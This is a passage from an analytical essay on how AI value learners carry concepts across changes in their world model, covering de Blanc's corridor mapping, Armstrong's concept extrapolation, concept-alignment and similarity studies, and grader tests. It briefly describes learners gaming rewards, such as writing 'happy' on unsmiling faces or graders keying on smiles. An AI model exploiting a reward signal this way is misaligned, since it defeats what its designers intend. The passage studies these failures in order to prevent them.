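To find φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other. If T₀ and T₁ hold the old and new transition probabilities for an action, and A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of each observation, the aim is

T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ, T₀ ≈ φT₁ψ, A₁ ≈ A₀φ, A₀ ≈ A₁ψ

Under the first condition, if we translate a state of the new model into the old model, make a prediction there, and translate that prediction back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. A program adjusts the two translations, φ and ψ, to reduce the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

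In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the map that de Blanc's program found and the resulting values for his goal. It also shows the values for a goal he did not consider, which is to stand at the third of the four old locations.

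| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the intuitive answer for de Blanc's own goal. The other goal, the third location, was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end of the old corridor. In the new corridor, those descriptions refer to locations 3 and 4 respectively, and the method maps the goal to location 4. The old values don't include which description the designers meant, so if they had wanted the agent two steps from the left end, it would now stand in the wrong place.

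De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The program found several different solutions from random starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs. His claim that a round trip between the models nearly recovers the starting point is generous, because an agent that starts in the middle of the longer corridor returns there only 28% of the time.

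A deeper limit, which matters more for values, is that the method by design uses only how states lead to one another and the sensor readings each state produces. If a happy person and a perfect imitation of one produced the same readings and responded identically to every action, a map that swapped them would score as well as the correct one.

### Armstrong's smiling faces

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats a change of physics as the extreme end of a wider range of cases. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the breakdown of the features a goal relies on "model splintering", and extending the concept across the break "concept extrapolation". A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but in hard cases an old concept can have several successors. For example, the everyday notion of temperature led both to a physical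 quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

His toy problem uses pictures of faces. Each smiling face has "happy" written on it and each unsmiling face has "sad", and these labels determine the learner's reward. The learner then gains the ability to change the writing. If its reward follows the written word, it can earn reward by writing "happy" on an unsmiling face.

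Armstrong wants the learner to detect when the facial expression and the written word no longer match, form a candidate reward for each, and determine which one the designers meant. The original labels fit both candidates, but a single new label for an unsmiling face with the word "happy" on it would decide between them.

Forming the right candidates is difficult. In a second problem, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label, so the pictures contain hundreds of usable features. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled pictures to find which features can occur separately. If the learner sees many zeros above ones, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit", but if it sees digits whose left and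 right halves don't match, it needs different candidates.

This improves on asking designers to list every possible misunderstanding, but it has a similar weakness. The learner separates features only after it has encountered, or can generate, a case in which they differ, so it could still overlook the mannequins.

By the time of the interview, Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI had published a benchmark for generating candidates and had worked on image classification. They aimed to extend the work to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting. Armstrong had also written a mathematical account that compares the probabilities two models assign to the same events. For instance, the ideal gas laws summarise a model of identical bouncing atoms well, but become slightly inaccurate when the gas contains several kinds of atom. Armstrong said the account was so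 general that he could easily build examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He thinks that which kind human values resemble is mainly an experimental question.

Armstrong also makes a bolder conjecture, which he says he has not proved. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the best-fitting explanation is that the designers want such videos. He believes the next best is that they want real people to be happy, so ruling out the first might be enough to lead the system to the intended concept. This seems more plausible for language models, which already have a detailed concept of a happy person. But ruling out the first explanation still leaves other wrong ones that involve real people, such as that the designers want a machine to alter people so that they are content with very little.

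Extrapolation also makes accepted verdicts a less reliable standard. Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he admits seems to contradict what the original writers intended. A test built from those writers' verdicts would have marked the better extension as an error.

### Do shared concepts have to come before shared values?

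Another approach is to give a system human-like concepts from the start, so that its picture of the world never drifts far from ours. *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, a paper by Kaj Sotala accepted at a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics, reviews evidence that the human brain generates concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms. A system built on similar rules might learn concepts such as well-being or rights, even though nobody can define them.

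Readers of *My new paper*, Sotala's announcement of the paper, asked how anyone could specify a concept without defining it. One compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it. Sotala explained that he meant building a system that can learn the concept without a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Pointing works between people because they have similar minds. The obstacles Sotala names are differences between machines and people: a machine lacks a human body, an evolutionary history and a place in a community that shares its concepts.

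*Concept Alignment* (2024) makes the stronger claim that shared concepts must come before any attempt to align values. A summary of Sotala's later project, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (2016), similarly states that systems must understand human values to respect them, and that this requires similar concepts.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put a version of this claim to the test. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a person's reward function R from a record of her behaviour, ζ. The standard method assumes that she plans with an accurate picture of how the world works:

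P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

Rane and colleagues also infer T̃, the simplified picture that she may be using instead:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer using the standard method concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

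The paper gives a limit on how much worse a system can do in the true task if it ignores her simplified picture:

gap ≤ γ · R_max · D / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D measures the largest difference between the true and simplified transition probabilities, from 0 to 2. With γ at 0.9, R_max at 1 and D at 0.1, the limit is 9. Total rewards in that setting run from −10 to 10, so a small misunderstanding could reduce the total by almost half of that range. But for an unnoticed doorway, D is 2 and the limit is 180, although the gap can't exceed 20. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for Alice, and the case depends on the experiments.

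Those experiments used three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks containing passages that people could overlook. In the hardest scenario, a simulated person preferred pink but hadn't noticed the passages. She saw a way to the pink goal in only one maze, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred her beliefs about the mazes gave the correct answer, pink.

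Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people. In the hardest scenario 70% correctly chose pink, and in the other three at least 98% were correct. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the fuller method and 0.76 with those of the standard one, but each figure rests on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the passages and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. So the study shows that people can use this explanation when an experimenter supplies it, which is easier than thinking of it themselves.

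The observer that succeeded did not share Alice's concepts. It knew about the passages and allowed for the possibility that she did not. This supports only the claim that a learner needs an accurate model of people's concepts, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title. The weaker claim still matters for validation because it applies to every label. An annotator who prefers an answer with an invented citation may not have realised it was invented. A reward model built on the assumption that she knew will infer that she likes invented citations, and more labels from equally misinformed annotators will strengthen that inference. Testers should record what annotators knew as well as what they chose.

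### Human-like similarity and learning values

Rane and colleagues gave their learner the right candidate concepts. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, instead varied how closely a learner's similarity judgments matched people's. A robot penalized for stealing candy should also avoid other thefts, but it can do so only if it represents them as similar to stealing candy.

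Their learners predict the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In a simplified case with two labelled actions, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, c is the similarity of the new action to each labelled one, and k is the similarity of the labelled actions to each other. Suppose two petty thefts each scored −10 and k is 0.5. If the learner agrees with people that a third theft has a similarity of 0.6 to the others, it predicts −8. If it thinks the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts about −1.3 and might go ahead.

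To test this on human data, Wynn and colleagues collected 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. One group of people rated the actions for ten qualities, including honesty and fairness. Another rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. The researchers took similarity scores from 20 language and embedding models and gave each set to a simple learner. The learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions with feedback, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

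Learners generally did better on the new actions when their similarity scores were closer to people's. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the ten qualities. The last column uses only the similarity scores between new actions and those the learner had practised on.

| Quality | All pairs of actions | Pairs of one practised and one new action |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
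| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was an exception because it depends on each person's abilities. As a control, they gave a learner similarities based only on the length of the descriptions. That learner made about 438 immoral choices per 1,000 on new actions, compared with about 18 for a learner given people's own similarity scores.

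The advantage may come partly from the similarity ratings. People could have rated two thefts as similar because both are wrong, in which case the ratings already contained some of the values the learner was supposed to discover.

A follow-up with nine language models also makes the finding less relevant to current graders. These models chose actions directly, and most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. The correlation between human-like similarity and their average score was only 0.1. GPT-4's similarity scores were the closest to people's of the 20 models, but the correlation was only 0.40, so a model can apparently learn people's moral ratings without closely matching their similarity judgements. Some of that mismatch may come from the wording, because the researchers asked people how "similar" two actions were but asked the GPT models how "related" they were.

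These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. The task was already too easy for the older models, so it could hardly distinguish between newer ones. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a harder task may be necessary. Their results are good evidence about simple learners with little data, but only a reason to investigate whether the same is true of a current grader.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

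Human-like concepts might also emerge without any special effort. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners converge on similar concepts because the world makes some ways of organising information much more useful than others. Sotala similarly suggests in *Concept Safety* (2015) that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and that learners will tend to find it. If so, a system that adopted a new physics would probably still have a concept close to "diamond" in its model, and ontology identification would mean locating that concept.

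Vision provides some support. A commenter on Sotala's post, jacob_cannell, notes that the brain's first visual area and most layered machine-vision systems learn similar filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. Sotala also cites research showing that people combine sight and touch nearly optimally, so in some domains the brain may already be close to the organisation a machine would find.

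He doubts that this holds for recent human activities such as abstract mathematics, for which evolution had little time to prepare the brain. Another commenter, torekp, identifies a more general problem. The best way to organise the data depends on what the learner is optimising, and we don't know exactly what evolution optimised in us.

Wynn and colleagues' similarity scores can serve as a rough test. All 20 models correlated positively with people, which suggests some common structure, but the correlations ranged only from 0.06 to 0.40. GPT-4 was far closer to people than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.40 against 0.15), as we would expect of a better model if the hypothesis were true, but the later GPT-4o scored slightly lower, at 0.36. Fifty actions and one question are too little to settle the matter, and it's hard to judge how low 0.40 is without knowing how closely two groups of people would match.

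Even if models converged fully on the same concepts, their values could still differ. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank words for freedom and love differently. The two families may have much the same concept of freedom but assign it different value.

The hypothesis is most convincing for concepts that help with prediction whatever one's goals are. "Carbon", for example, is useful to anyone who wants to know how materials behave. How "licensed pilot" applies can depend on one's goals. If an experienced pilot from abroad arrives at a flying event without a local licence, the organisers could reasonably treat her as licensed or unlicensed, depending on whether they care more about safety or the law. Well-being and rights probably have a core that many learners would find, and borderline cases that depend on human purposes.

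### Checking a grader across descriptions

A team can test its own grader without settling the natural abstraction hypothesis. One check is redescription, in which testers describe an accepted case in terms of a different picture of the world and see whether the verdict stays the same.

| Ordinary description | Redescription | Verdict that both should receive |
|---|---|---|
| The vault contains a diamond | The vault contains a crystal of nuclei with six protons, each bonded to four others like it | Contains diamond |
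| A seller denies a crash that he remembers | A man with a memory of the collision utters a sentence intended to make the buyer believe there was none | Dishonest |
| A machine holds a miserable woman's face in a smile | A current keeps the muscles at the corners of her mouth contracted, while she longs for it to stop | Not happy |

*Reward Auditor* changed the spelling, synonyms or language of a story but kept the same kinds of objects in it. This test goes further by changing the objects. If a grader gets the first column right and the second wrong, its verdict probably depends on familiar vocabulary.

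The test is fair only if the redescription keeps everything that matters to the verdict. If a description of the third case mentioned only the muscles, it would leave out the woman's misery, and a good grader should then reply that there isn't enough information. People who understand both vocabularies need to check each pair before the grader sees it. The test also needs cases that have different verdicts but sound alike in the new terms. Humans can only write redescriptions in terms they already understand, so passing the test provides little assurance about a model of the world that no one has learned to interpret.

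Testers can also ask people and the grader how similar each pair of cases is with respect to the concept, rank the pairs by each set of answers, and calculate the rank correlation. This might expose, for example, a grader that has learned to detect smiles rather than happiness.

| Pair of cases | People's rating (0–100) | Grader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A happy guest who smiles, and a contented man who never does | 80 | 20 |
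| The same guest, and a grieving host who smiles | 30 | 95 |
| The grieving host, and the contented man | 10 | 15 |

People and the grader rank the first two pairs in opposite orders but agree on the last. The rank correlation is still a respectable 0.5 even though the grader has the wrong concept, so the average is a poor pass mark. Testers learn more from the pairs where the rankings differ most, which here identify the smile as the source of the disagreement. The results of Wynn and colleagues also suggest concentrating on pairs that join a training case to an unfamiliar one, because errors on those pairs did the most harm.

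### Can a narrow set of cases guarantee the rest?

All these checks use cases that people can judge. There is an argument that no method based on such cases can guarantee correct verdicts on cases that people can't judge.

Suppose a system guards a diamond in a vault, and designers want to know whether a complicated plan will keep it there. They can label easy cases, such as plans that move only one part of the vault. They ask for a method that, from those labels, produces an answerer with two properties. It must never say "yes, the diamond is there" when it isn't, and it must correctly say "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. This sounds modest, but the designers could use the method repeatedly:

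1. They label the easy cases and run the method.
2. The resulting answerer says "yes" to a new case. Since it never does so wrongly, they can add that case to the labelled set.
3. They run the method on the larger set, which yields another new case, and so on.

If the method always works, the process continues until no cases remain. The method would then have used a few labels about simple vault plans to produce correct answers about everything that could happen to a diamond, including events that would force people to rethink what they mean by "the diamond".

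Revising a concept to fit a new picture of the world usually depends on what people value. For example, a surgical system might rebuild a pet dog as its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have labelled only ordinary healthy and sick dogs, so the system couldn't learn of the danger from those labels. Nobody would mind if the system mirrored a diamond, and rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless. To know that mirroring is dangerous for the dog but not for the diamond, the system has to know what people want from each, and the labels don't include that information.

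The argument is informal, and its weakest point is the assumption that the method keeps working. A method could succeed on the first set of labels and then fail to extend them past some point. Designers could also exclude ambiguous cases from the question, or let the answerer reply "ambiguous". A planner could then stay with plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, and would never need to know whether diamond dust counts. This is a good reply for diamonds but less convincing for the dog, because the answerer has to recognise that mirroring is where it should stop, and nothing in the owner's labels indicates this.

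Underdetermination leads to the same conclusion, because labels alone can't distinguish between two concepts that both fit all of them. A guarantee therefore has to come from an assumption about which concepts are possible, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, or from information beyond the labels. Language models have plenty of this information from training on text about veterinary medicine, food and what people want for their pets. A model may well get the mirrored dog right, but the designers would then be relying on what it learned from that text, which they never tested with their labelled cases.
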